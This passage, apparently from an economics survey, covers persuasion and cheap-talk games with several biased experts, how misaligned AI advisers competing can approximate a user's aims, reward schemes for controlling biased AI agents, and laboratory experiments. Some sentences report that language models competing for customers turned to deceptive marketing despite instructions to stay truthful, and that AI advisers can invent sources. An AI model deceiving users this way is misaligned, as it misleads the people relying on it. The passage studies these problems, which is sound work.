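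If the builder's lawyer can also order a test, she will choose one that settles the matter, and the owner will win only the cases he should. Each side can add to the information the other has produced but can't remove it, and if leaving a question open helps one of two opposed parties, settling it helps the other. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, study this game with any number of persuaders and conclude that competition does not reduce the information revealed, whether it comes from adding persuaders, making their interests less alike, or having them choose tests separately instead of together.

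Their persuaders can run any test they like at no cost. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg, 2021) instead limits each of two rival firms to a pass-or-fail test of its own product, and each firm chooses how hard its test is. A buyer who relies on the results picks the worse product about 23 per cent of the time. She would be wrong at least 25 per cent of the time if both firms had to take the same test, and 17 per cent of the time if she chose the two tests herself. The firms tend to choose tests that are too hard, and banning the hardest fifth or so of tests helps the buyer very slightly.

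### When showing or hiding evidence costs something

Preparing a document for court takes lawyers' time, publishing it may give away secrets, and hiding it can bring a fine. In their main model, Kartik and colleagues ask how such costs change what a first expert shows when a second expert arrives. Each expert may hold a separate piece of evidence about a yes-or-no question, such as whether the builder was at fault, and each wants to push the judge's estimate of the probability as far as possible in one direction. Once the answer is known, one expert's evidence reveals nothing more about the other's.

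If neither showing nor hiding evidence costs the experts anything, adding a second expert doesn't change what the first one shows, so the judge has more evidence.

Now suppose the owner's lawyer would give up as much as seven percentage points of the judge's estimate to avoid the expense of showing a document. His evidence puts the chance of fault at 45 per cent, and if he stays silent the judge will estimate 38. If only he can show evidence, he is indifferent between showing it and staying silent. If the builder's lawyer can show evidence too, he expects hers, on average, to move the judge from 38 towards 45, the figure he believes to be true. He then loses less than seven points by staying silent, so he does not show the document. In general, he discloses less when the builder's lawyer reveals more.

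If he instead loses seven points by hiding evidence, the effect reverses. He is indifferent between showing and hiding his evidence when it points to 30 per cent and silence would leave the judge at 37. But he expects the other lawyer's evidence to move the judge's estimate down towards 30, so hiding gains him less than the seven points he loses, and he shows more of his evidence.

Kartik and colleagues found that this holds whether the experts' biases are alike or opposed, because the first expert's reasoning depends on how informative the second one is, not on which way she leans. It also holds when the experts report in turn and when the judge doesn't know their biases, which caused a good deal of trouble in cheap talk. But it requires the experts' payoffs to be linear in the judge's estimate, and with other preferences the effects can reverse.

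A second expert always helps the judge when hiding evidence is costly, but may harm her when showing it is costly. In one example, fault has a probability of 0.5, and each lawyer has evidence 80 per cent of the time. That evidence is conclusive in 30 per cent of cases and otherwise right with probability 0.7. Showing it costs a lawyer 0.36, on a scale where moving the judge from certainty of one answer to certainty of the other is worth 1. A lone lawyer shows everything that favours his client, and the judge's loss is 0.1864. With a lawyer on each side, both show only conclusive evidence, and her loss rises to 0.19.

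That is an increase of 2 per cent, and it requires a cost of more than a third of the largest possible stake. The example shows that an opposed expert can do harm, but gives little indication of how often. Oddly, if the cost rises to 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which one lawyer gives up, the other goes back to showing everything favourable, and the judge's loss returns to 0.1864.

In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, Kartik, Lee and Suen found that if experts must spend resources to find evidence, a decision maker may prefer a single biased expert even when an oppositely biased one is available.

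### When lying costs something

Much advice is stronger evidence than mere words but weaker than proof. A newspaper or an expert witness can misstate the facts, but a bigger misstatement risks more damage to reputation or a heavier penalty. Sanesi and Vaccari model this with an expert who reports a number and loses more the further it is from the truth. The expert wants the decision maker to choose one of two actions more often than she should. They compare relying on that expert alone with consulting two experts who have opposite biases and both know the truth.

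When experts' claims are cheap talk, adding a second expert may not help, because the decision maker may still listen only to the first. This can't happen if lying itself makes an expert worse off. An expert she ignored would gain nothing by lying, so he would tell the truth, and then she should listen to him.

Two experts are still not always better than one. With a lone expert, the game has many equilibria. At one extreme, many different states produce the same report, and at the other, the decision maker learns almost everything. Which equilibrium she gets depends on how sceptical she is of favourable reports. If she is sceptical enough, she does better with a lone expert than with a competing pair, much as the sceptical judge did better without the builder's lawyer.

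To make the one-expert and two-expert games comparable, Sanesi and Vaccari apply the same rule to both. Roughly, the decision maker cannot find a report more persuasive than nearby reports merely because experts use it often. The rule selects the least informative equilibrium of the one-expert game and a single outcome of the two-expert game. Under this rule, the opposed pair is better when the two experts are mirror images of each other, and also for any given bias of the second expert if that expert's cost of lying is high enough. The decision maker does make some mistakes with the pair that she would avoid with one expert, because the second expert sometimes persuades her against the right action. These mistakes disappear as the second expert's cost of lying rises.

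The comparison is only as convincing as the rule, which Sanesi and Vaccari describe as an assumption about how the decision maker reads reports. If she could choose to read them more sceptically, she would have less need of the second expert. They also find no general benefit from making the second expert more biased. The reliable gain comes from making it costly for that expert to lie.

Decisions that are better for the decision-maker may not be better for everyone combined. When the experts' own stakes are counted, a lone expert's distortion can raise total welfare. Sanesi and Vaccari give an example in which competition between experts lowers total welfare by about 0.2 per cent.

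### Courts, lobbyists and AI advisers

All of these situations occur in court. In ordinary litigation, parties can withhold documents and must pay to prepare the ones they show. Kartik and colleagues warn that in this situation, adding a second side may make the first less forthcoming. Prosecutors in the United States have a legal duty to hand over evidence that helps the accused, so they risk a penalty for hiding it, and more sources should help. Witnesses can lie but risk punishment for perjury, as in Sanesi and Vaccari's model.

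A lobbyist's figures on jobs or costs are often checkable, while a warning about how an industry will react to a law is closer to cheap talk. Lobby groups also pay for their own research, as Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates do, and can usually withhold an unfavourable study. Legislators can be sceptical about the missing study only if they suspect it exists. An opposed lobby that has commissioned its own study is therefore most useful on subjects unfamiliar to legislators. Where the law requires disclosure, withholding evidence can be punished. In 2015 American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

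An AI adviser that cites sources is like the owner's lawyer, as long as the user opens the sources. The adviser can leave out a source but cannot change its contents, and a second adviser with the opposite leaning has reason to supply what the first omitted. Showing one more source takes an AI system almost no effort, so a second adviser is unlikely to make the first share less, though reading the sources still takes the user time.

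If the user doesn't open the sources, an AI adviser can misdescribe or invent them. Its advice is then a claim that may be false, and lying is penalized only if somebody checks and the developer trains the model on the result. The same is true of two language models that debate before a human judge, except that each can point out the other's false citations.

Consulting opposed advisers does not help reveal a source that neither wants to show. Two advisers may disagree about everything the user asks and still share a reason to keep quiet about something else, like the two shops with the faulty heaters.

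## Several misaligned AI experts: when the user's aims lie between theirs

A hawk and a dove are clearly opposed because they disagree about a single number. Opposition is harder to define for a dozen AI models whose developers want different things on many questions. A doctor might consult one model that favours a particular company's drugs and another that avoids any treatment a patient could sue over. These two are not opposites, but neither has quite the same aims as the doctor. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that covers such a group. No single expert's aims have to match the user's, as long as some weighted average of the experts' aims does.

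### The convex hull condition

Give each party a *utility*, a score for every combination of action and state. Write u(a, y) for the user's score when she takes action a in state y, and U₁, U₂ and so on for the experts' scores. The condition holds if there are weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

−ε ≤ w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + c − u(a, y) ≤ ε.

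The *convex hull* of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, so the condition means that the user's utility lies within ε of the hull of the experts' utilities. The constant c does not matter, because adding the same amount to every outcome's utility changes nobody's choices.

The hawk and the dove meet the condition exactly. If their biases are b and −b, their scores are −(a − y − b)² and −(a − y + b)². The average is −(a − y)² − b², which is the minister's own score minus a constant. If the hawk wants three battalions too many and the dove wants one too few, putting a weight of 1/4 on the hawk and 3/4 on the dove also gives the minister's score minus a constant. Two hawks fail the condition because any weighted average of their scores still favors too many battalions. More generally, no weighting can remove a bias that all the experts share.

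Nobody has to know the weights or calculate the average. The weights appear only in the proof that competition helps the user.

### Three drug companies and a doctor

Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor who consults several medical models, each built or sponsored by a drug company. Each model favours better treatments, other things being equal, but also favours its own company's drugs.

For example, suppose three companies each make one drug, and only one of the three suits the patient. Each drug is equally likely to be the right one. The models can tell which it is, but the doctor can't. The right drug is worth 10 points to the patient and a wrong one 4. Each company counts the patient's points and adds 8 if the doctor prescribes its own drug. Company A therefore prefers its own drug even when another is right, since 4 + 8 is more than 10.

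The bonus always goes to exactly one company, so the average of the three companies' scores is the patient's benefit plus 8/3. The condition therefore holds with ε = 0, even though each company would like to mislead the doctor two times out of three.

Now suppose that no model reveals anything, and that the doctor, with nothing to go on, always prescribes drug A.

| | Patient | Company A | Company B | Company C | Average of the companies |
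|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model reveals anything | 6 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 8.67 |
| At least one model is honest | 10 | 12.67 | 12.67 | 12.67 | 12.67 |

Company A likes this arrangement, but B can raise its score from 6 to 12.67 by making its model honest, so silence is not an equilibrium. The same is true of any other arrangement that leaves the patient with less than 10 on average. The companies' average would then be below 12.67, so at least one company would score below 12.67 and would gain by making its model honest.

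If company C pushed its drug twice as hard, with a bonus of 16, weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would restore the balance. But balancing works only if every company whose drug is a serious option takes part and the doctor has no option that all the companies dislike. If she could also prescribe nothing, the companies' average would favour any drug over no drug by 2.67 points. If no drug were worth 10 to the patient and any drug 8, all three companies would do better to keep quiet and split the prescriptions, like the two shops whose heaters had the same fault.

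### The proof

Let V be the user's expected score if she consulted one perfectly aligned expert. Collina and colleagues prove that she gets at least V − 2ε in every equilibrium among the misaligned experts. The proof compares an equilibrium with what would happen if one expert switched to the answers a perfectly aligned expert would give. E denotes an average in the equilibrium, and E′ denotes an average after the switch.

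1. **E′[u] ≥ V.** After the switch, the user could ignore everyone else and listen only to the honest expert, which would give her V. She will do something different only if it is at least as good.
2. **E′[Uᵢ] ≤ E[Uᵢ] for every expert i.** In an equilibrium no expert gains by departing alone, and switching to honesty is one way of departing.
3. **E′[w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …] ≤ E[w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …].** This multiplies each expert's inequality by that expert's weight and adds them up. The weights must not be negative, since a negative weight would reverse an inequality.
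4. **V − c − ε ≤ E[u] − c + ε.** The weighted sum is always within ε of u − c. The left side of the previous line is therefore at least V − c − ε, and the right side is at most E[u] − c + ε.
5. **E[u] ≥ V − 2ε.** The constant c cancels.

The inequalities in step 3 can be added only if the switch has the same result whichever expert makes it. Otherwise E′ would mean something different for each expert, and the sum could not be turned into the user's score. Collina and colleagues ensure the result is the same by assuming that one honest expert could tell the user her best action, which she then takes whichever expert told her.

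### What the proof assumes

Each developer commits to a way of answering before the user asks anything. Collina and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that a developer fixes a model's weights at great expense and then releases it. Commitment also removes the babbling equilibrium, because the user can see that a model has become honest and respond. Collina and colleagues expect models of cheap talk to become more relevant as AI agents keep more memory and change over time.

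Commitment makes the dove unnecessary, because a lone hawk would choose to commit to exact reports. Two hawks would do the same, although they fail the convex hull condition. The condition is therefore sufficient for a good outcome but not necessary, and with squared penalties it adds nothing once the experts can commit. Competition matters more in the drug company example, because company A on its own would prefer to commit to silence.

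The user also has to respond optimally, which means knowing how each model chooses its answers and drawing the right conclusions from them. Real audiences often fail to do this. In the simulations of *Moloch's Bargain*, language models competed for customers, voters and social media users, and a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. An audience that rewards deception isn't responding optimally, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

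The assumption that an honest expert could tell the user her best action holds if a model can pass on everything it knows. Collina and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee that needs only approximate learning. In every round, the user tells every model her honest estimate of each action's value. At the end she picks an action at random, with actions she rates higher more likely to be chosen. Her information and the models' also have to overlap, so that learning one makes the other less valuable. The guarantee improves very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With three possible treatments and utilities between 0 and 1, the proof needs about ninety trillion rounds to get her estimates within 0.1 of the truth with 90 per cent probability.

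Finally, the developers have to take each other into account. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor scores 2 for convicting a guilty defendant, 1 for convicting an innocent one, and 0 for an acquittal. The defence lawyer scores 2 for acquitting an innocent defendant, 1 for acquitting a guilty one, and 0 for a conviction, so the two lawyers' scores always add up to the judge's.

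If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. An "innocent" report then leaves the judge with even odds, and she acquits. Despite hearing both lawyers, she gets a third of her verdicts wrong and scores 5/3 on average instead of 2. These strategies are not an equilibrium. A prosecutor who knew what the defence lawyer was doing could say "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for nearly every innocent one. The judge would then convict almost everyone, and the prosecutor's score would rise from 2/3 to nearly 5/3. The defence lawyer would do better to reveal the truth in reply, and by the theorem the judge gets every verdict right in any equilibrium. So collecting answers from models with opposed leanings isn't enough if their developers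 designed each one as though it were the user's only adviser.

### Testing every model and choosing one

In another version of the game, the user evaluates all the models, picks the one that serves her best on average, and then uses only that one. A hospital might do this when it signs a contract with a single supplier.

If company B makes its model honest while the others stay silent, the hospital picks B's model. The patients get 10 points instead of 6, and B gets 12.67 instead of 6. The result would be the same if C had switched instead, because the hospital would use only the honest model. The proof therefore no longer has to assume that an honest expert could tell the user her best action. In every equilibrium, she gets within 2ε of what the best possible single adviser could give her, even if that adviser couldn't convey everything it knew.

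The condition can also be weaker. It needs to hold only on average, and only for outcomes that occur in equilibrium or with an honest model. The user no longer consults opposed experts and needs them only as possible replacements for the one she is using. Their developers must still care what she does after she turns them down, as a drug company would.

### Evidence on the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted averages of imperfect models come close to a target. In one test, a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, stood in for the user. They prompted it to judge 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset as an ordinary person with common sense would, scoring each on a scale from 0 to 100. A larger model then reworded the prompt 100 times, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the scenarios again under each rewording. These 100 versions represented developers' imperfect attempts to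 match the user.

Another test used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. The target was the average rating that real people gave each film, and the experts were 100 rewordings of a prompt to rate films as an average viewer. In both tests, Collina and colleagues fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the squared error on the rest. The table gives the reduction in error compared with the best single expert when all 100 were available.

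| | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that add up to 1 | about 52% | about 71% |
| Any weights that are not negative | about 52% | about 75% |
| Experts with a weight above zero, in the second case | about 18 | about 26 |

A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single expert. That counts against one reason to expect the condition to hold. Collina and colleagues show that if each developer aims at the user's utility with independent errors, a simple average of enough models will come close to it. By their formula, with ten actions and a hundred states, about 530 models are enough for a 95 per cent chance that the average is never off by more than 0.1. But rewordings of one prompt to one model do not produce independent errors, and the market has far fewer than 530 developers.

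The results were similar when the experts had clearly different outlooks. The ETHICS experts included a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a social justice advocate, and the MovieLens experts were fans of six genres.

The ETHICS target came from the same model as the experts, which probably made it easier to match. Collina and colleagues therefore also used OpinionQA, a dataset of answers from real people and nine language models to American opinion surveys. They sampled 50 people from each survey and tried to reproduce each person's answers from the models' answers. The best weighted combination consistently beat the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models.

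These tests measure average error, whereas ε is the largest error over all actions and states. The average error can be small even if the error is large on the question where the user most needs help. The models also had nothing at stake in the answers, so the tests can help show whether the condition holds, but not what developers would do when it does.

### Simulated competition

To study competition itself, Collina and colleagues simulated the version of the game in which the user picks one model. The simulations used at most six experts and no language models. Each expert was a column in a table of numbers, giving its utility for every action in every state. The researchers invented two of the tables and based one on the ratings of MovieLens users who were fans of particular genres.

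Each expert started with the advice that would serve it best if the user followed it, and the user picked the expert whose advice served her best. The others then took turns offering different advice. An expert won her over only if its new advice was better for her than what she was getting and the result was also better for the expert. The process stopped when no expert could make an offer that was better for both. Collina and colleagues also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user.

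The simulated user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees. She usually did better, but in a few cases she did exactly that well, so the bound can't be improved in general. Going from one expert to two often brought a large gain. According to the abstract of the conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition did not always help when the condition failed. The simulated user knew exactly what each expert's advice was worth to her, so the simulations didn't test how she would fare if she misjudged it.

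### Users who want different things

The theorem assumes one user, or many who all want the same thing. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend it to users with different aims and find that the result depends on whether a developer can give different users different answers.

Suppose Ann and Ben have the same illness, and each will go without treatment unless a model reveals which treatment is right. Company 1 gains 1 point if Ann gets the right treatment and 3 if Ben goes without. Company 2 gains 1 point if Ben gets the right treatment and 3 if Ann goes without. If each company has to release one public model, neither will make its model honest, because the company would gain 1 point and lose 3, so neither Ann nor Ben learns which treatment is right.

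If the companies can personalise their models, company 1 will inform Ann and company 2 will inform Ben. Each company ends up with 1 point instead of 3, but neither can stop the other. If a version of the convex hull condition holds for each user separately, personalisation gives every user nearly what an aligned model would, in every equilibrium. For public models, Collina and colleagues needed a stronger condition, in which each developer's utility is a weighted sum of the users' utilities.

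They checked both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users. The weaker condition fitted better as they added models. Among political groups, the very conservative were consistently the hardest to match. Errors were 30 to 40 per cent larger for the stronger condition than for the weaker one.

### Rewards that depend on the gap between two agents

So far the user has only listened and chosen. A developer can also reward AI experts for what they do, which allows another use of opposed biases. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes a scheme that rewards two agents according to the gap between their actions.

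Suppose the minister has two borders that need the same number of battalions, and she puts one AI agent in charge of each. Both agents know the right number, but agent 1 prefers a number that differs from it by b₁, and agent 2 one that differs by b₂. She doesn't know either bias. She can reward their decisions however she likes, at no cost to herself.

If the user knows that the agents' biases are equal and opposite, she can penalise them for disagreeing. Suppose agent 1 wants to send one battalion too few and agent 2 one too many. If each agent's penalty is 4.5 times the square of the gap between their numbers, agent 1 sends a tenth of a battalion too few and agent 2 a tenth too many.

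Penalising disagreement equally doesn't work when the biases are unequal. If agent 1 wants one battalion too few and agent 2 wants two too many, a heavy, equal penalty makes them agree on half a battalion too many. The minister has to penalise the agent with the larger bias more heavily. Suppose she knows only that agent 2's bias is always twice agent 1's, in the opposite direction. In Bergemann and colleagues' scheme, she could penalise agent 1 by about 2.83 times the squared gap and agent 2 by about 6.17 times. With the biases above, agent 1 then sends 0.15 too few and agent 2 sends 0.15 too many.

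In general, the scheme needs a known curve b₂ = f(b₁) that slopes downward and passes through zero, so that when one agent wants too much the other wants too little. The minister also chooses a small number η, which was 0.1 in both examples. For each pair of biases on the curve there is exactly one equilibrium:

a₁ = θ − (η/2)(b₂ − b₁) and a₂ = θ + (η/2)(b₂ − b₁),

where θ is the right number.

The gap between the two actions is therefore η(b₂ − b₁), and dividing it by η gives the difference between the biases. In the example, 0.3 divided by 0.1 is 3. Only one pair on the curve, −1 and 2, differs by 3, so the gap determines both biases. For each extra battalion, the rewards use the gap to take away from each agent as much as its bias would have added, whatever that bias is. The agents don't have to report anything beforehand.

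The minister's total loss over the two borders is (η²/2)(b₂ − b₁)². She can make it as small as she likes by shrinking η, but she can't set η to zero, because the gap would disappear, along with the information it gives about the biases.

The agents gain nothing from their private knowledge of their biases, but only because the minister knows the curve they lie on. Suppose she uses the rewards designed for a ratio of two, but the biases are really −1 and 1. The agents then miss by an average of a third of a battalion in the same direction, and no choice of η reduces that average. If both agents wanted one battalion too many, they would agree, and she would have no gap to learn from. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that biases may not lie on a curve, in which case the scheme can't guarantee the right action, and they leave open how best to link the rewards.

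They also assume that both agents know the right number exactly. If each made its own small errors, a heavy penalty for disagreement would push each agent towards the number it expected the other to choose and away from what it had learned about its border. A smaller η makes the penalty heavier, so with imperfect agents the minister would have to keep η well above its limiting value.

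## What people and language models do as opposed experts

In most of these models, an opposed expert is worth having only if the decision maker responds well to contradictions, and theory alone does not settle how she will respond. Economists and political scientists have therefore run experiments in which people play these roles and are paid according to the outcome. More recently, researchers have had language models play the expert.

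### The committee game with real players

Battaglini and colleagues ran the 1989 committee game as an experiment. Two players, or in some groups only one, advised another player, who decided for the legislature under either the open or the closed rule. The experimenters also varied how biased the advisers were.

The legislature decided better with the biased advisers than it would have without advice. Less information reached it when the advisers' biases were more extreme, as the theory predicts. The data also supported the theory's prediction that the legislature's decisions are less slanted under the open rule than under the closed rule.

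Battaglini and colleagues do not list a third prediction, that the closed rule wastes less information, among those they found evidence for. When the biases were less extreme, the open rule's advantage on slant outweighed whatever the closed rule gained in information. The 1989 formulas predict this for biases below one and a half battalions.

In the 1989 equilibrium, adding a dove to a mildly biased hawk removes most of the loss. But in the laboratory, decision-makers were no better informed with two advisers than with one, according to a review of such experiments in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024). The difference was much smaller than the theory predicts because a lone adviser revealed more than the equilibrium allows, while a pair did not reveal everything.

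Lone experts in laboratory experiments tend to reveal more than theory predicts, which experimenters call *overcommunication*. The usual explanation is that many people dislike lying, even to a stranger and even when they would gain by it. If the first expert already reveals most of the truth, a second can add little.

Battaglini and colleagues conclude that their results support the informational theory overall. That is fair for the theory's predictions about what happens as biases grow or rules change. But a minister deciding whether to hire a dove as a second adviser needs the comparison between one adviser and two, where the large gain the theory predicts did not appear.

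### A second opinion, given in turn

The same thing happened when the advisers spoke one after the other. *The limited value of a second opinion* (Minozzi and Woon, 2019) varied the number of advisers, the size of their biases, and whether the biases were alike or opposed. In theory, an opposed first speaker can remove nearly all of the loss left when a mild hawk advises alone, while a second hawk can never help.

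The advisers changed their messages from one condition to another, but the decision makers extracted the same amount of information in every condition, and more than the theory predicts. Minozzi and Woon think the advisers followed a simple strategy of naive exaggeration, which the decision makers recognised and corrected for.

Suppose the border needs five battalions, and a hawk who knows this says "six and a half" because hawks overstate the need. A minister who has dealt with a few hawks subtracts about one and a half. If her correction is roughly right, she has already learned most of what he knows, and a dove who says "three and a half" gives her the same information again.

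According to Albertazzi and colleagues, an experiment by Bayindir and others (2020) found no statistically significant overcommunication with two advisers, whether they spoke at the same time or in turn. Laboratory experts therefore seem to reveal more information than the theory predicts when they are alone, but not reliably when they have a rival.

### Advisers who know their own bias and nobody else's

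A minister can correct for exaggeration only as well as she can estimate the bias. In a pair of experiments, Minozzi and Woon hid the advisers' biases from the decision maker. In *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment* (2012), they drew the state from the whole numbers between −100 and 100. One adviser wanted an action up to 50 above the state, and the other wanted one up to 50 below it. On the minister's scale of twelve battalions, each bias would be between zero and three battalions. Each adviser knew his own bias but not his rival's. The software put the players into new groups every round, for 24 to 32 rounds, so nobody could build a reputation.

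Their model of this game shows why exaggeration can get out of hand. Each adviser dislikes lying to some degree, and his tolerance for it is a number λ between 0 and 1. The decision maker takes the midpoint of the two reports, which is her best response when the advisers are mirror images of each other. Working through an adviser's best reply gives

his exaggeration = λ × (twice his own bias + the exaggeration he expects from his rival).

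Each adviser therefore exaggerates partly to get what he wants and partly to offset the other's exaggeration. If the average bias is s and the average tolerance is μ, the average exaggeration is 2μs/(1 − μ). With an average bias of one and a half battalions and a tolerance of 0.5, each adviser overshoots by three battalions, twice his bias. With a tolerance of 0.9, he overshoots by 27, which is more than the whole scale. As the distaste for lying disappears, the equilibrium exaggeration grows without limit.

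The two exaggerations harm the minister less than their size would imply, because they mostly cancel at the midpoint. Suppose both tolerances are one half, the hawk's bias is two battalions and the dove's is one. The hawk overshoots by three and a half battalions and the dove undershoots by two and a half, so the midpoint is half a battalion too high. In general, when the tolerances are equal, the error is λ times the difference between the two biases.

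To change how much people minded lying, Minozzi and Woon called the advisers "Lobbyist A" and "Lobbyist B" and the decision maker "the Legislator" in half of the sessions. In a 2010 Gallup poll, 61 per cent of respondents had rated the honesty of lobbyists low or very low. In early rounds, the supposed lobbyists exaggerated more in response to their own biases than players with neutral labels did. By the last round the two groups behaved alike, and both exaggerated persistently. Minozzi and Woon conclude that competition crowds out the aversion to lying. If so, adding an opposed expert erodes the candour that made lone experts informative.

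In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two advisers with private biases reported at the same time. In the jamming equilibrium, the advisers drown out each other's information. Participants' reports carried more information than that equilibrium predicts, but they exaggerated more over time and communication broke down. Neither learning from past rounds nor a few steps of reasoning about the opponent fully explained the pattern. The advisers knew they had to exaggerate but did so too little, and they responded less to their own bias and their rivals' past behaviour than would have maximized their payoffs.

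Albertazzi and colleagues describe that experiment's outcome as close to full revelation, which fits with the unravelling only if communication started from a high level. The unravelling also suggests that about 30 rounds of practice may be too few to show where two competing experts end up. An AI adviser retrained on millions of conversations gets far more practice.

### Advice on two issues at once

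Opposed experts have done better in laboratory experiments when they advise on two issues. Battaglini showed, in the case of the general and the air marshal, that the minister can learn everything if she asks each expert about the matter on which that expert agrees with her. *Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) tested this result with 249 students in New York.

One experiment replaced the scale with two circles, with a point drawn on each in whole degrees, so the decision maker had to find one pair out of 129,600. On a scale, some pairs of reports imply an impossible state, but a circle avoids this problem because it has no ends. Two experts saw both points, and each recommended a point on each circle. In each round, every player earned $20 minus $8 for each 45 degrees between the decision and the pair of points that player wanted, with a minimum of $5.

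Vespa and Wilson then rotated the biases. In one treatment, each expert was biased on one circle only. In another, the experts were biased in opposite directions on one circle and in the same direction on the other. A third treatment fell between these two. The size of the biases stayed at about 60 degrees, and a fully revealing equilibrium existed in every case. The table shows the decision makers' scores on a scale where 0 is babbling and 100 is always being exactly right.

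| Treatment | Biases on circle 1 | Biases on circle 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert biased on one circle | 0° and +60° | +60° and 0° | 77% |
| In between | −30° and +50° | +50° and +30° | 56% |
| Opposed on one circle, alike on the other | −45° and +45° | +45° and +45° | 39% |

When each expert had one unbiased subject, the decision makers found the exact pair of points 58 times in 240 tries. In the other two treatments combined, they did so once in 665 tries.

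The decision makers failed mainly because they treated the two circles as two unrelated problems. In all three treatments, most experts exaggerated in the direction of their own bias, roughly as the equilibrium requires. Noise in their recommendations explains at most half of the lost information.

The earlier example of the border that needs five battalions and three squadrons shows what they missed. The hawk wants more battalions, the dove wants fewer, and both want more squadrons. Suppose each exaggerates by the same number on battalions as on squadrons, but the minister doesn't know either one's number. The dove says four battalions and four squadrons, and the hawk says seven battalions and five squadrons.

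The minister can use the experts' disagreement on each subject to correct the midpoint of their claims on the other. The midpoint of the battalion claims is five and a half. Both experts lean the same way on squadrons, and the hawk's squadron claim is one higher than the dove's, so he must be exaggerating by one more than she is. This raises the battalion midpoint by half, so the right number of battalions is five. The midpoint of the squadron claims is four and a half. The experts lean in opposite directions on battalions, where their claims are three apart, so three is the sum of their exaggerations. Their average exaggeration is therefore one and a half, and subtracting it from the squadron midpoint leaves three squadrons.

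This arithmetic is easy, but hardly anyone did it. In the treatment that resembles this example, the best response adjusts each decision by half the gap on the other circle. Vespa and Wilson estimated the actual adjustments at 0.02 and 0.05, neither distinguishable from zero. Neither changing the display nor extending the final practice as decision maker from five rounds to fifteen helped much.

Within a single circle, people used the experts' recommendations sensibly. If the experts leaned in opposite directions, people took a weighted average and gave more weight to the less biased expert. If both leaned the same way, many picked the recommendation that looked less exaggerated and subtracted a fixed amount from it.

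The fixed amount that decision makers subtracted was too small. On the circle where the two experts shared a bias, the experts exaggerated by a little over 50 degrees on average, and the decision makers took off about 29. The final decisions were on average 19 degrees off in the direction both experts wanted. On the circle where the experts were opposed, the average error was only 2.5 degrees. Opposition protected people from being pushed one way, even though they reasoned crudely, but it did not make their individual decisions precise. One person's errors typically varied by 78 degrees from round to round on the opposed circle, and by 55 degrees on the shared one.

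Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), whose experiment Vespa and Wilson discuss, also found results close to full revelation when each expert was unbiased on one subject. Less information got through when a lying expert could produce a pair of reports that implied an impossible state. Two experts conveyed more than one in that experiment. The successes with two experts thus come mainly from cases in which the decision maker can believe each expert on a different question, without having to work out who is lying.

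### When a lie has a price

Albertazzi and colleagues ran an experiment with two opposed experts whose lies cost them money. In it, 192 students at Trento played 30 rounds. In each round a computer drew a whole number from −100 to 100, usually near zero, and showed it to both experts. The decision maker had to say whether the number was positive, and earned 600 points for a right answer and 200 for a wrong one. One expert earned 1,200 points if the decision maker said "positive" and 400 if she said "negative", and the other expert's rewards were the reverse. An expert lost eight and a third points for each unit by which he misreported the number. In half of the design only one of the experts could report.

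Decision makers were wrong 27.8 per cent of the time with one expert and 26.0 per cent with two. Total spending on lying roughly doubled when both experts could report, so the three players jointly earned less. The share of truthful reports fell from 56.5 per cent to about 49 per cent.

Both versions of the game have an equilibrium without mistakes. An expert gains 800 points by persuading the decision maker and loses 800 by lying by 96 units. If she believes "positive" only when the first expert reports at least 96, he would lose more than he gains by reporting 96 after seeing a negative number. But an expert who has seen a 3 also has to report 96 to be believed, and loses 775 points by doing so. The players never settled on such a wasteful equilibrium. The decision makers were sometimes too sceptical and sometimes too trusting.

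Comparing the two reports helped only when they agreed. If both experts reported a negative number, the decision makers chose "negative" 98 per cent of the time, and if both reported a positive one, they chose "positive" 99 per cent of the time. If each expert reported a number that favoured his own side, the decision makers split almost evenly between the two choices. The overall error rate shows that they gained very little from weighing one claim against the other. The even split alone doesn't prove that they ignored the size of the reports, since the larger claim could come from either side about equally often.

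### A language model as the only expert

Given the laboratory results, the main thing to find out is how an AI adviser behaves when consulted alone. Adding an opposed adviser can help a lot if the lone one blurs the truth as the theory predicts, but much less if it reveals more than the theory predicts, as people do.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the hawk's position and logged 39,569 calls. In each call, a model received a state between 0 and 1, a bias b and the payoff rule, and sent one message. The bias was either zero or one of four positive values from 0.01 to 0.12. The researchers fixed the main design before collecting any messages. A statistical program then acted as the decision maker and estimated the state from each message. The researchers left one model, Llama-3.3-70B, out of the pooled results because it broke the required format in 16 per cent of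 its calls.

The models reported the true value plus their bias, not an interval. For example, a model with a bias of one would report six battalions if the border needed five, and 8.3 if it needed 7.3. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. When the bias was zero, every model reported the true value.

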